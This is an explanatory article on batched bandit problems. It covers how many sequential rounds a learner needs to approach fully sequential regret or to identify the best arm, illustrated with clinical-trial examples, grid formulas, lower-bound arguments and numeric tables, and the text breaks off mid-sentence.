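# How many sequential rounds of experiment a learner needs: batched bandits and the minimum number of research cycles

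## Rounds, trials and regret: how the question is set up

A batched bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error in which many trials run side by side and the learner sees results only at certain points. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to work out how much a learner loses when there are few such points. They have proved that a learner must stop, read the results and plan again at least a certain number of times, however many trials run in parallel. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler in front of several machines with unknown payouts has to find the best one while paying for every pull.

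A clinic will treat 1,000 patients who have the same illness, giving each one of two treatments. It can enrol any number of patients at once, but an outcome takes six months to show. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, but the clinic does not know this. If it treats everyone now, half with each treatment, it loses about 50 cures compared with giving everyone A. If it treats one patient at a time and learns from each, it loses far fewer cures but takes 500 years. The useful plans fall between these two, treating patients in batches and using the results of each batch to choose treatments for the next.

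### The parts of the model

Each treatment is an *arm*, and K is the number of arms. One patient on one treatment is a *trial*, and T is the total number of trials. A *round* is a set of trials that the clinic fixes before it sees any of their results, and M is the number of rounds. Most papers call a round a "batch". The *gap*, Δ, is the best arm's average reward minus another arm's, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

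*Regret* is the total reward lost by not using the best arm in every trial. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, write it for two arms as

R = Δ × E[N]

where N is the number of trials that went to the worse arm and E[N] is its expected value. With more arms, each inferior arm has its own gap and its own count, and regret is the sum of the products. An even split of the 1,000 patients gives 0.1 × 500 = 50.

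The last piece is the *grid*, the list of trial counts at which rounds end. A grid of (200, 1,000) means a first round of 200 patients and a second of 800. Suppose the clinic splits the first round evenly and then gives every remaining patient whichever treatment did better. A normal approximation gives these figures:

| Patients in round 1 | Chance that B looks better | Expected patients on B | Regret |
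|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 329 | 33 |
| 200 | 8% | 161 | 16 |
| 800 | 0.2% | 400 | 40 |

If the first round is small, the clinic will often pick the wrong treatment, and if it is large, too many people get B before anyone looks at the results. For this gap, 200 is close to the best size, but the clinic would have to know the gap to choose it. Perchet and colleagues point out that two rounds are enough to achieve regret of the best possible order if the gap is known. More rounds are needed because the clinic doesn't know the gap.

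A grid can be static, with the size of every round fixed before the first trial, or adaptive, with each size chosen using earlier results. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the two-arm theory to K arms. It calls adaptive grids more powerful and more practical, but proves that they do essentially no better than the best static grid.

### From one round to T rounds

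With M = 1 the clinic fixes every treatment assignment in advance, so no learning can happen, as Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) note in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*. An even split then gives a regret of Δ × T/2, which grows in proportion to the number of patients. With M = T the clinic sees each result before it treats the next patient. The best policies keep regret on the hardest problem to the order of √(KT), so a hundred times as many patients means only about ten times the regret.

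Using results as they arrive helps even in a very small trial. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, considers two treatments whose cure rates are initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Any plan that ignores results cures half the patients on average. The best plan that uses each result cures 5/9 of them when there are four patients and about 65% when there are 100. Someone who knew the better treatment from the start would cure two thirds.

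Research on the problem began with this fully sequential case. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1933 proposal by William Thompson to assign more patients to whichever treatment looked more promising so far. In 1952 Herbert Robbins studied a cruder rule: keep a treatment after a success, switch after a failure. Most of the clinical literature that followed assumed that each patient's outcome is known before the next patient needs treatment. Doctors rarely used the designs. A major reason, according to Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013) in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, is that they reduce statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real difference between treatments.

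Perchet and colleagues started from the fact that real trials run in groups. They compared their own round sizes with UCB2, an earlier algorithm that updates far more often. For a study with a six-month outcome, their round sizes would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could use as many as 56 rounds, or 28 years. The practical problem is therefore how few rounds a learner can use and still perform about as well as one that sees each result immediately, which is how Tuynman and Degenne (2025) frame it in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*.

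### Counting cycles

A *cycle* here means a round followed by analysis that somebody then uses. When the aim is low regret, M rounds contain M − 1 cycles, because the results of the last round arrive after all T trials are over, too late to be used. Perchet and colleagues call exploration in the last round "pointless", and their policy uses that whole round on the arm with the best average so far. The clinic's two-round plan contains one cycle, in which it enrols 200 patients, waits six months, reads the results and commits.

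In medicine, the last round can be ordinary practice rather than an experiment. Berry recounts how Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton independently introduced a "patient horizon", which counts the people treated after a trial as well as those in it. T is then the number of people who will ever receive one of the treatments. A pilot, a full trial and general use make three rounds and two cycles.

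The count changes when the learner only has to name the best arm at the end. In *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017), an algorithm with M rounds gives its answer after round M, so it uses the results of every round, and M rounds make M cycles. Tuynman and Degenne count the same way, by the number of times the learner observes results. Comparing a regret theorem with a best-arm theorem therefore requires subtracting one from the number of rounds in the regret theorem, which matters when the totals are as low as three or four.

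### Why more parallel trials do not help

None of these theorems limits the size of a round. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that a round can contain any number of trials and can repeat one arm any number of times. In the regret theorems, the round sizes must add up to T, but the trials can be divided among consecutive rounds in any way, and the lower bounds hold for every division. Those bounds therefore still apply to a clinic that builds enough beds for 900 patients at a time. A cap on round size can raise the number of rounds needed but cannot lower it.

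An enormous first round is unattractive because it puts many trials on poor arms. The clinic chooses those trials before seeing any results, so it has to spread them over all the arms. If the number of trials didn't matter, one sufficiently large round would distinguish any two treatments that really differ. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm does work with a single round, but it needs more trials in total. "However many run in parallel" therefore means that a round can contain any number of trials, but either each poor trial counts as a loss or the total number of trials is limited.

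### Three goals

How many rounds a learner needs depends on the standard it must meet. The least demanding standard is *minimax regret*, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. For two arms this is of order √T, and roughly log log T rounds are enough to reach it, which is a very small number for any realistic T.

The problem is hardest when the gap Δ is intermediate in size. Perchet and colleagues give the best achievable regret over a known number of trials T, up to constant factors, as the smaller of ΔT and log(TΔ²)/Δ, where the logarithm counts as 1 if it falls below 1. With a million trials, a gap of 0.5 gives regret of about 25, because the learner can identify the worse arm almost immediately. A gap of 0.0001 gives 100, because even choosing the worse arm every time loses very little reward. A gap of 0.001 gives 1,000, which is √T, because the difference is large enough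 for the losses to add up but too small to detect for most of the million trials.

If a policy has only a worst-case guarantee, its loss is bounded at about 1,000 on all of these problems, so it may lose hundreds of trials' worth of reward on the easy one, where 25 was possible. *Instance-dependent regret* is a stricter standard that requires the loss to be close to the best achievable for the gaps actually present. A learner needs more rounds to meet it, because it must be able to stop early if the gap is wide and carry on if it is narrow.

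The third goal is *best-arm identification*, where losses along the way do not count. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two medical examples. In a trial for a severe disease, a wrong treatment harms the patients taking part, so regret is the right measure. A company testing formulas for a skin cream finishes testing before sales begin. It cares about the quality of the cream it finally sells, so testing a weak formula counts as no greater loss than testing a strong one.

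One might expect a policy with low regret to be good at the final choice too. Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit on this. They measure the final choice by its *simple regret*, the gap between the best arm and the arm the learner recommends. Suppose a policy keeps its total regret after n trials below a constant times ε(n) on every problem. Then for any three or more yes-or-no arms with distinct success rates below 1, there is some ordering of the arms for which its expected simple regret is at least

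(Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant. The best regret policies have ε(n) = log n, and the expression then shrinks only like a power of n. Sampling all arms equally makes simple regret shrink exponentially. The mechanism is plain enough: a policy with low regret soon almost stops testing the arms that look inferior, so if it has misjudged one of them it is slow to find out. The result concerns long runs, though. Bubeck and colleagues also found that for small or moderate n a policy built for low regret can make the better final choice.

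Best-arm identification has two versions. In the *fixed budget* version, the number of trials is set and the learner tries to minimize the probability of error. In the *fixed confidence* version, which Tuynman and Degenne study, the permitted probability of error is set, say at 5%, and the learner tries to meet it with as few trials as possible.

### Assumptions that any application inherits

The list of arms is fixed before the first trial. In the model, a clinic can drop a treatment halfway through, but it can't add a new one that the first results suggest.

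The model assumes that noise is independent from trial to trial, so averaging over many patients removes it. But if all 500 patients in a round come through one hospital in one bad winter, they share an influence that adding more patients to that round won't average away. A second round in another season might. The model therefore sometimes overestimates the value of large rounds.

The setup also assumes that each arm's average reward stays the same from the first round to the last. Robertson and colleagues name time trends as one source of bias in clinical trial estimates. Esfandiari and colleagues dropped the assumption entirely, allowing any sequence of rewards, even one designed to mislead the learner. They showed that matching the best sequential regret then takes at least on the order of √(T/K) rounds. For a million trials (T) and ten arms (K), that is about 300 rounds, ignoring constants,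 compared with a handful when rewards are stable. Drift in a real clinic is presumably milder, but the comparison shows how much the small number of rounds depends on stable rewards.

The usual setup also tacitly assumes that the learner has enough memory to keep a running record for every arm. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) proves that, when T is large enough, a learner with W bits of memory needs at least on the order of K/W rounds to come near the best worst-case regret. This limit matters for a search over millions of candidates with little storage, but a clinic comparing two treatments with ordinary records can ignore it.

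Finally, the two regret goals count the reward lost on each poor trial. That suits experiments on patients but not simulations. Bubeck and colleagues came to their version of the problem through programs that play Go, which simulate sequences of moves before choosing one. Simulating a bad move takes the same computing time as simulating a good one. In experiments like that, the regret theorems count a loss that does not occur, so the best-arm theorems are the ones to use.

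## Rounds needed for near-optimal regret in the worst case

A learner that sees every result immediately can keep its worst-case regret to the order of √(KT), for T trials of K arms. With only M rounds, the best it can do is of order

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

up to factors that grow with the logarithms of K and T. Perchet and colleagues proved this for two arms, and Gao and colleagues extended it to any number. The exponent of T is 1 for one round, 2/3 for two, 4/7 for three, 8/15 for four and 16/31 for five. It approaches 1/2, the exponent of the fully sequential learner. The remaining difference is 1/(2(2^M − 1)), which slightly more than halves with each extra round. The number of rounds needed therefore grows only like log log T, the logarithm of the logarithm of T. In base 2, the logarithm of a million is about 20, and the logarithm of 20 is about 4.3.

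### The two-round case

Statisticians first studied the two-round case. According to Perchet and colleagues, Somerville and Maurice analysed a plan that tests two arms in the first round and then commits to one, and proved that its regret is of order T^(2/3) whatever the gap between the arms.

The exponent follows from how fast noise averages out. Suppose single results have a standard deviation of about 1 and no gap is larger than 1. An average over t trials is off by roughly 1/√t, so a learner can usually detect a gap well above 1/√t but can do little better than guess when the gap is well below that.

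Let the first round contain t₁ trials, split evenly between the two arms. If the gap is close to 1, half of those trials lose about one unit each, so the loss is of order t₁. If the gap is about 1/√t₁, the first round's results often favor the wrong arm, and the learner may then use that arm for nearly all of the T trials, for a loss of order T/√t₁. A longer first round increases the first loss and reduces the second. Both are of order T^(2/3) when t₁ = T^(2/3). For a million trials, the first round should contain about 10,000, and the worst-case regret is of order 10,000, compared with √T = 1,000.

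Colton took a Bayesian approach, which weights the possible gaps by how likely they seem beforehand. Perchet and colleagues report that researchers in this tradition typically recommend a first round of order √T, or 1,000 trials out of a million. Such a short first round greatly reduces the loss when the gap is large, but in the worst case the loss T/√t₁ rises to T^(3/4), about 32,000.

### Round sizes for any number of rounds

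With more rounds, the costly gaps are those that the learner just fails to detect at the end of a round. Suppose the rounds end after t₁, t₂, … trials and the gap is about 1/√t_m. At t_m the results are still inconclusive, so the learner has to go on testing both arms until t_(m+1). By then it has lost about t_(m+1)/√t_m. Perchet and colleagues choose the grid so that, leaving logarithms aside, this loss is the same number, a, in whichever round it occurs:

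t₁ = a and t_(m+1) = a√t_m

The first equation limits the loss from large gaps. Working forward gives t₂ = a^(3/2), t₃ = a^(7/4) and t₄ = a^(15/8), and in general t_m = a^(2 − 2^(1−m)). The last round has to end at T, which determines a:

a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

So a is both the length of the first round and the order of the worst-case regret. For a million trials the recursion gives these plans:

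| Rounds (M) | Exponent of T | Rounds end after (trials) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,680; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,580; 63,100; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250; 44,200; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 |

In the four-round plan, the first round takes less than 0.2% of the trials and the last takes about 60%. The clinic with 1,000 patients would end its three rounds after about 52, 373 and 1,000 patients. Perchet and colleagues' own grid includes a logarithmic correction, which in the three-round plan for a million trials lengthens the first round from about 2,700 trials to about 3,900 and ends the second at about trial 95,000.

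Clinical trials more often use rounds of equal size, which is a poor choice for regret. With M equal rounds, the first contains T/M trials, and half of them go to the worse arm even when one arm is so much better that a small number of trials would have been enough to tell the two apart. With five rounds, a million trials and a gap of 0.5, an equal first round has 200,000 trials and loses 50,000 units of reward, while the first round of the uneven plan has 1,250 trials and loses about 300. Perchet and colleagues measure *excess regret*, the amount by which a policy's regret exceeds the best achievable for the gap in question. With equal rounds, its worst value is of order T/M. Reducing that to √T takes √T rounds, or 1,000 rounds for a million trials. A very small number of rounds is therefore enough only if the first round is short and the later ones grow steeply.

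### The policy, step by step

Gao and colleagues call their policy batched successive elimination. It uses the grid above and works as follows.

1. At the start, all K arms are active.
2. In each of the first M − 1 rounds, the learner tests every active arm the same number of times.
3. At the end of each of those rounds, it averages all the results so far for each active arm. It permanently drops any arm whose average trails the leader's by at least √(γ log(TK)/τ), where τ is the number of trials each active arm has had and γ is a constant that sets how strict the test is.
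4. In the last round, it uses only the active arm with the highest average.

The margin in step 3 is wide because dropping the best arm is irreversible and could reduce the learner's reward in every remaining trial. With γ = 12, the smallest value that Gao and colleagues' proof covers, the probability of dropping the best arm, or of keeping a clearly inferior one too long, is at most 2/(TK). For two arms, a million trials and four rounds, the margins at the three reviews are about 0.47, 0.074 and 0.030. An arm that is truly worse by 0.1 will almost certainly survive the first review and be dropped at the second, after about 31,500 trials. The last round needs no margin, so the learner chooses the arm with the higher average even if its lead is tiny, a step Perchet and colleagues call "go for broke".

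With more than two arms, each elimination leaves more trials for the arms that remain. If ten arms are active, each gets a tenth of the round, but the last inferior arm to be eliminated may be getting half. Gao and colleagues bound the total regret by adding up these shares, 1/K, 1/(K−1) and so on up to 1/2. The sum is about log K, which is one of the logarithmic factors that the headline formula leaves out.

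The √K in the formula also comes from dividing the trials among the K arms. After t trials, each arm has been tried about t/K times, so the smallest detectable gap is about √(K/t) instead of 1/√t. Every loss in the recursion grows by a factor of √K, and the round sizes don't change.

### Why no policy can do better

Any policy with M rounds faces the same losses, t₁ and t_(m+1)/√t_m. Perchet and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible worlds. In one, arm A has an average reward of Δ and arm B an average of 0. In the other, the averages are swapped. Arm A is the right choice only in the first world, so to do well in both, a learner must be able to tell from its results which world it is in.

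How well it can tell depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different the data from two sources tend to look. After t trials the divergence between these worlds is tΔ²/2, whichever arms the learner has tried. A standard inequality then shows that the probability of a wrong choice in the first world and the probability of a wrong choice in the second must add up to at least

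½ × e^(−tΔ²/2)

Now consider the round that runs from t_k to t_(k+1). Throughout it the learner has only the results of the first t_k trials. Set Δ = 1/√t_k. The expression above is then about 0.30, so on average over the two worlds at least 15% of all trials up to t_(k+1) go to the worse arm. In at least one of the worlds the regret is therefore no less than

0.15 × t_(k+1)/√t_k

For the first round, when the learner has no results, the same inequality with Δ = 1 gives a regret of at least t₁/4.

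The learner fixes its grid without knowing the gap, so it has to keep t₁, t₂/√t₁, and so on up to T/√t_(M−1) all small. If all M terms are below some number a, then t₁ is less than a, t₂ is less than a^(3/2), t₃ is less than a^(7/4), and so on up to T, which is less than a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). So a has to exceed T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), which is the regret the policy achieves, up to constants and logarithms.

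For K arms, Gao and colleagues use K worlds, each with a different best arm. The learner has to divide t trials among the arms, so each arm gets about t/K trials on average, and a gap of about √(K/t) goes undetected. The lower bound therefore also has a factor of √K.

### Round sizes chosen along the way

The proof above requires a static grid because it uses a gap just too small to detect at a known time. If the learner sets its grid as results arrive, or at random, no single gap is the worst for every grid it might produce.

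Gao and colleagues get around this with M fixed checkpoints, T₁ to T_M, placed where the ideal rounds would end. However the learner sets its M rounds, some round j starts before T_(j−1) and ends at or after T_j. The first round to reach its own checkpoint does this, since the round before it ended short of T_(j−1). There is always such a round because the final one reaches its checkpoint by ending at T. During round j the learner cannot detect a gap of about √(K/T_(j−1)), and the loss is of the same order as before.

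An adaptive learner can't reliably place the long round where it does no harm, because that requires knowing roughly how large the gap is. The learner decides on the long round before it has T_(j−1) results, and with so few results the data look much the same whether or not a gap of the harmful size is present.

Up to constants, the resulting lower bound is the static one divided by M². One factor of M arises because the harmful event could fall in any of the M rounds, so the proof guarantees only that it has probability at least 1/(2M) in some round. The other arises because the proof shrinks the gaps in proportion to 1/M to make the possible worlds hard enough to tell apart. The log log T conclusion still holds, because the numbers of rounds that matter here are at most of order log T, which makes M² at most of order (log T)².

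At realistic sizes, however, this bound is very weak. The proof for adaptive grids gives a constant of 1/(576M²). For two arms, four rounds and a million trials, it guarantees a regret of at least about 0.24, which is less than the loss from a single bad trial with a gap of 1. Gao and colleagues have therefore shown that adaptive grids do not improve the rate at which regret grows, but adaptive grids might still reduce regret by a factor of two or three at a particular T.

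Gao and colleagues left open whether the M² factor can be removed, and their 2019 conference slides listed removing it first among future directions. The question still seems to be open. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound for adaptive rounds in a related problem, where the rewards follow a smooth function of the option chosen, but that bound is also weaker by a factor polynomial in the number of rounds.

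Adaptive round boundaries can help a lot when the learner has extremely little memory. *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits* (Lyu and Huang, 2026) studies a continuous range of options in which similar options have similar rewards. If the learner can carry only one bit of memory, fixed round boundaries leave its regret proportional to T, so it learns essentially nothing. With adaptive boundaries, regret falls as the number of rounds rises. Presumably the learner can use the time at which a round ends to store information that doesn't fit in the single bit. A learner that keeps ordinary records doesn't need to do this.

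Sometimes the learner does not choose the rounds, for example when a review board meets on its own schedule or a data provider releases results when it is ready. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) gives a regret bound that holds for any schedule. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order √(αKT), where α is the largest ratio of a round's length to the number of trials before it.

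If each round is no longer than all the earlier ones together, α is about 1 and batching does not change the order of magnitude of the regret. A million trials take about 20 rounds if each round doubles the running total. If results come often at first but one round of 900,000 trials starts after the first 10,000, α is 90 and the bound is about 9.5 times √(KT). This bound is much too high for a well-designed grid. Qiao and Wu count the first round as if one trial preceded it, so the four-round plan above has an α of about 1,580 and a bound of 40 times √(KT), while the rate for that plan is 1.6 times √(KT).

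### From log T to log log T

The UCB2 algorithm, published in 2002, in effect works in rounds and achieves near-optimal regret with about log T of them. The improvement to log log T came from *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013), which studies a learner that is penalized each time it switches arms. If the rewards can drift, this penalty raises the attainable regret to order T^(2/3). Gao and colleagues credit the same paper with showing that log log T rounds are enough when the rewards are stable.

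A learner that uses few rounds can also switch arms rarely. It can test arm A for the first half of a round and arm B for the second half, then start the next round with B, so it switches at most once per round. Perchet and colleagues used this to improve the earlier regret bound for few switches slightly, from √(T log log log T) to √T. Their larger contribution was to find the best regret for each fixed number of rounds M, including the two, three or four rounds that a clinical programme might have, and to prove that no policy on a static grid can beat it by more than logarithmic factors.

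### How many rounds for a given number of trials

Dividing the M-round rate by the fully sequential rate gives the cost of having few rounds:

T^(1/(2(2^M − 1)))

The table shows this factor for four values of T, each the square of the one before.

| Rounds (M) | T = 10³ | T = 10⁶ | T = 10¹² | T = 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 52 |
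| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |

To stay within a factor of 2 of the sequential rate, a learner needs three rounds for a thousand trials, four for a million, five for 10¹² and six for 10²⁴. The last round does not count as a cycle, so these correspond to two, three, four and five cycles.

Squaring T adds about one round to the number needed, because the exponent contains 2^M. Squaring T doubles log T, and one more round slightly more than halves the exponent, so the factor ends up slightly lower than before. The diagonal of 1.6 entries in the table shows that a learner with four rounds and a million trials is about as close to the sequential rate as one with six rounds and 10²⁴ trials.

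Adding a second round brings by far the largest improvement. At a million trials, it cuts the ratio of regret to the sequential rate from 1,000 to 10. Each further round reduces the ratio to slightly less than its square root, giving 2.7 with three rounds, 1.6 with four and 1.25 with five. A learner would need seven rounds to get within 10% of the sequential rate. With M = log₂ log₂ T rounds, the ratio is close to √2 for any large T, so regret is about 40% above the sequential rate.

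### Rates and actual losses

These figures compare growth rates and leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which at a million trials can be larger than the differences in the table.

Perchet and colleagues' lower bound includes constants, so it can be evaluated at a specific T. For two rounds, the bound comes from balancing t₁/4 against T/(4√e × √t₁). When T is a million, these are equal at a t₁ of about 7,165, and both are then about 1,790. Every two-round policy on a static grid therefore has a worst-case regret of at least about 1,790, which is above the √T of 1,000. The same calculation for three rounds gives only about 440, so the bound doesn't rule out a worst-case regret below √T with three rounds. The fully sequential optimum is itself √T multiplied by some constant, so "within a factor of 2" describes the formula and isn't a guarantee for a learner with a million trials.

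With two rounds, the best worst-case regret can be computed directly. For two arms with normally distributed results, a standard deviation of 1 and gaps of at most 1, it is about 3,900, achieved with a first round of about 7,800 trials. The rate formula gives 10,000, about 2.6 times the computed regret, and the lower bound is 1,790, a little under half of it.

The guarantees for the policies are looser still. Perchet and colleagues prove their upper bound only when 2^M ≤ log(2T)/6, which for four rounds requires more than 10⁴¹ trials. Gao and colleagues' bound covers any T, but it includes logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. In their four-round plan for two arms and a million trials, the worst loss depends heavily on γ, which sets how strict the test is. By a normal approximation, the worst loss with γ = 12 is roughly 12,000, which occurs when an arm that is worse by about 0.06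 survives the second review and receives half the trials until the third. With γ = 1, which Gao and colleagues used in their own experiments, the worst loss is about 2,600, compared with 1,585 from the formula alone.

The theorems are more reliable about how the required number of rounds changes with T. A constant-factor error in the regret shifts the number of rounds only slightly, because each round has a large effect on the exponent while M is small. The tolerance could change the answer, because once the factor in the table is near 1, a further round reduces regret less than a better choice of test would.

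### Many arms

Gao and colleagues let the gaps be as large as √K, so with 100 arms one arm may be better than another by 10 standard deviations of the noise. That is a mathematical convenience, and it makes the first round more expensive, since each of its trials can lose √K. Where rewards are success rates, no gap can exceed 1. The first round then costs only t₁, while the later losses are still t_(m+1) × √(K/t_m). Balancing them again gives a regret of order

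T^p × K^(1−p), with p = 1/(2 − 2^(1−M))

For two rounds this is T^(2/3) × K^(1/3), and for three it is T^(4/7) × K^(3/7). Zhang, Ji and Zhou (2022), in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits*, found the same pattern in a broader problem, with the number of unknown coefficients in place of K. They attribute the difference from Gao and colleagues' √K to the size of the rewards each paper allows.

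In their problem each patient arrives with a set of measurements, and the expected result of a treatment is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The learner must find a rule for assigning treatments. This is harder than finding one best treatment for everybody, but the number of rounds hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that log₂ log₂ T + 1 rounds, with the double logarithm rounded up, are enough to match the sequential rate up to logarithmic factors, which means six rounds for a million patients. An earlier proof of the log log T result for this problem applied only if T was at least of order d³², where d is the number of weights. With ten weights that would be 10³² patients, so the theorem had no practical application until Zhang and colleagues extended it to every T of at least d.

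For ordinary arms with gaps of at most 1, the cost of having few rounds is

(T/K)^(1/(2(2^M − 1)))

relative to √(KT). This is the same expression as in the table, with the number of trials per arm in place of the total. A search over 1,000 candidate treatments with a million trials has 1,000 trials per candidate, so the first column applies and three rounds keep it within a factor of 2. With only two candidates and the same million trials it would need four. A longer list of candidates raises the regret itself, since √(KT) grows with K, but for a fixed number of trials it does not raise the number of rounds.

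## Rounds needed to do nearly as well on easy problems

The four-round plan for a million trials starts with a round of 1,580. If one arm is better by 0.5, about 790 of those trials go to the worse arm and lose about 395 units of reward. A learner that sees every result immediately loses only about 25. In plans built for the worst case, adding rounds shrinks the first round towards √T, here 1,000 trials, but never below it, so the loss at this gap always stays above 250.

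A minimax guarantee allows this waste, but the stricter, instance-dependent standard does not. Perchet and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of that standard with the *competitive ratio*, which is the largest value, over all gaps, of the policy's regret divided by the best achievable regret for that gap. At a gap of 1, the four-round plan has regret of about 790 and the best achievable is about 14, a ratio of 57.

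### Rounds that grow by a constant factor

Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect a gap of Δ, but it can act on the evidence only when a round ends. If each round ends b times as late as the one before, the learner uses at most b times as many trials as it needed, whatever the gap. On this *geometric grid*, rounds end after b, b², b³ and so on trials. The last of the M rounds must end at trial T, so b = T^(1/M).

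Gao and colleagues run their elimination policy on this grid as well. For K arms with a smallest gap of Δ, they prove that its regret is at most of order

K × T^(1/M) / Δ

up to logarithmic factors. The factor T^(1/M) is the cost of having few rounds. For two arms, Perchet and colleagues get a slightly smaller factor, (T/log T)^(1/M), which for six rounds and a million trials is 6.5 instead of 10.

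The table gives the formulas' values for a million trials and two arms. The last two columns give the order of the worst-case regret, first on the geometric grid, where it is T^((M+1)/(2M)), and then on the grid built for the worst case.

| Rounds (M) | Factor T^(1/M) | Geometric rounds end after (trials) | Worst case, geometric grid | Worst case, minimax grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000; 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
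| 3 | 100 | 100; 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,680 |
| 6 | 10 | 10; 100; 1,000; and so on | 3,160 | 1,120 |
| 20 | 2 | 2; 4; 8; and so on | 1,410 | 1,000 |

Keeping the factor at 2 for every gap therefore takes 20 rounds, or 19 cycles, whereas four rounds, or three cycles, were enough to stay within a factor of 2 of the worst-case rate. The difference widens as T grows, because the stricter goal takes about log₂ T rounds. That is 10 rounds for a thousand trials, 20 for a million and 40 for 10¹², compared with three, four and five for the worst-case goal.

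With few rounds, the geometric grid's short early rounds limit the reward lost when one arm is plainly better, but when the gap is narrow they leave the learner poorly informed before the long final round. Perchet and colleagues simulated the grids with two arms and five rounds, and Gao and colleagues with three arms and three rounds, both with a gap of 0.1. The minimax grid generally did better in both simulations. However, establishing a gap of 0.1 takes a few thousand trials, so neither simulation covered the easy problems on which the geometric grid has its advantage.

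With many arms, K/Δ can overstate the loss, because it treats every inferior arm as if it were as hard to rule out as the closest rival. Esfandiari and colleagues replace it with the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms. Suppose the best of ten arms has an average reward of 1, one rival has 0.9 and the other eight have 0. K/Δ is 100, but the sum is 18. Their algorithm fixes the number of trials per surviving arm instead of the size of the whole round, so a round shrinks when arms drop out.

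Their bound comes with explicit constants:

9 × T^(1/M) × ln(2KTM) × (sum of 1/Δ)

For two arms with a gap of 0.1, a million trials and 20 rounds, this is about 3,300, while the formula for the sequential optimum gives 92.

### Why the number has to grow with log T

The lower bound reuses the argument with two possible worlds. For a round that runs from t_k to t_(k+1), a gap of 1/√t_k costs at least 0.15 × t_(k+1)/√t_k. Multiplying by the gap gives

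Δ × regret ≥ 0.15 × t_(k+1)/t_k

The M ratios t₁, t₂/t₁, …, T/t_(M−1) multiply to T, so at least one of them is T^(1/M) or more. Therefore, however the learner sizes its rounds, Δ times the regret is at least 0.15 × T^(1/M) at some gap Δ. A sequential learner keeps Δ times the regret to order log T at every gap. A batched learner can match this only if T^(1/M) is not much larger than log T, so M must be at least of order log T / log log T.

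For a million trials, log T / log log T is about 5, well short of 20. The theorems leave this gap open because the policies' guarantees multiply T^(1/M) by a logarithm and the lower bound does not. The lower bound is weaker still with its constant included. The quantity 0.15 × T^(1/M) is 150 for two rounds, 15 for three and 4.7 for four, compared with a log T of 13.8. So the bound clearly rules out two rounds, is borderline for three and allows four.

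A learner that chooses round sizes along the way still needs on the order of log T / log log T rounds. Gao and colleagues' bound for adaptive grids is again smaller by a factor of M², which is too little to change that order. Their proof assumes normally distributed results, and Qiao and Wu extend the underlying inequality to yes-or-no outcomes, such as cured or not cured, for gaps of up to 1/8. Esfandiari and colleagues show that increasing the number of rounds from a fixed multiple of log T to T improves regret by at most a constant factor.

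### When the learner knows how large the gap is

Two rounds are enough for a learner that knows the gap between the arms. It can make the first round just long enough to detect a gap of that size, then use the arm that did better for the whole second round. It still needs the first round to find out which arm is better.

The table shows how much this knowledge helps with two arms, a million trials and normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the regret of a learner that sizes its first round for a gap of 0.1, whatever the true gap is.

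| True gap | Best first round (trials) | Regret with that round | Regret with a first round of 4,550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 77 | 1,140 |
| 0.1 | 4,550 | 265 | 265 |
| 0.01 | 131,000 | 960 | 3,690 |

The best first round for a gap of 0.01 is more than 400 times as long as the best one for a gap of 0.5. A learner that doesn't know the gap has to end a round near each of these points and near all the points between them, which is why the geometric grid needs so many rounds. A learner that knew from earlier experience how large the effects are would need fewer.

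Rough knowledge of the gap also reduces the number of rounds needed. If a clinic knows from similar drugs that the gap lies within a twofold range, the number of trials needed to detect it lies within a fourfold range. Three rounds, each doubling the running total, cover that range, and a fourth uses the result. If the clinic knows the gap only to within a factor of ten, the number of trials varies by a factor of 100, and the same reasoning gives nine rounds. Both are well below the 20 rounds needed with no knowledge of the gap.

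### Three rounds in the limit of very long runs

Some theorems about the *leading constant* of regret as T goes to infinity appear to contradict the need for log T rounds. For two arms and normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that regret eventually grows at least as fast as 2 log T/Δ. A policy whose regret matches this bound, including the constant 2, is *asymptotically optimal*.

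Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, attain it with an average number of rounds that does not grow with T. Policies that test both arms equally and then commit for good can do no better than 4 log T/Δ, because the comparison contains noise from both averages. Jin and colleagues' policy removes most of one source of noise in four stages:

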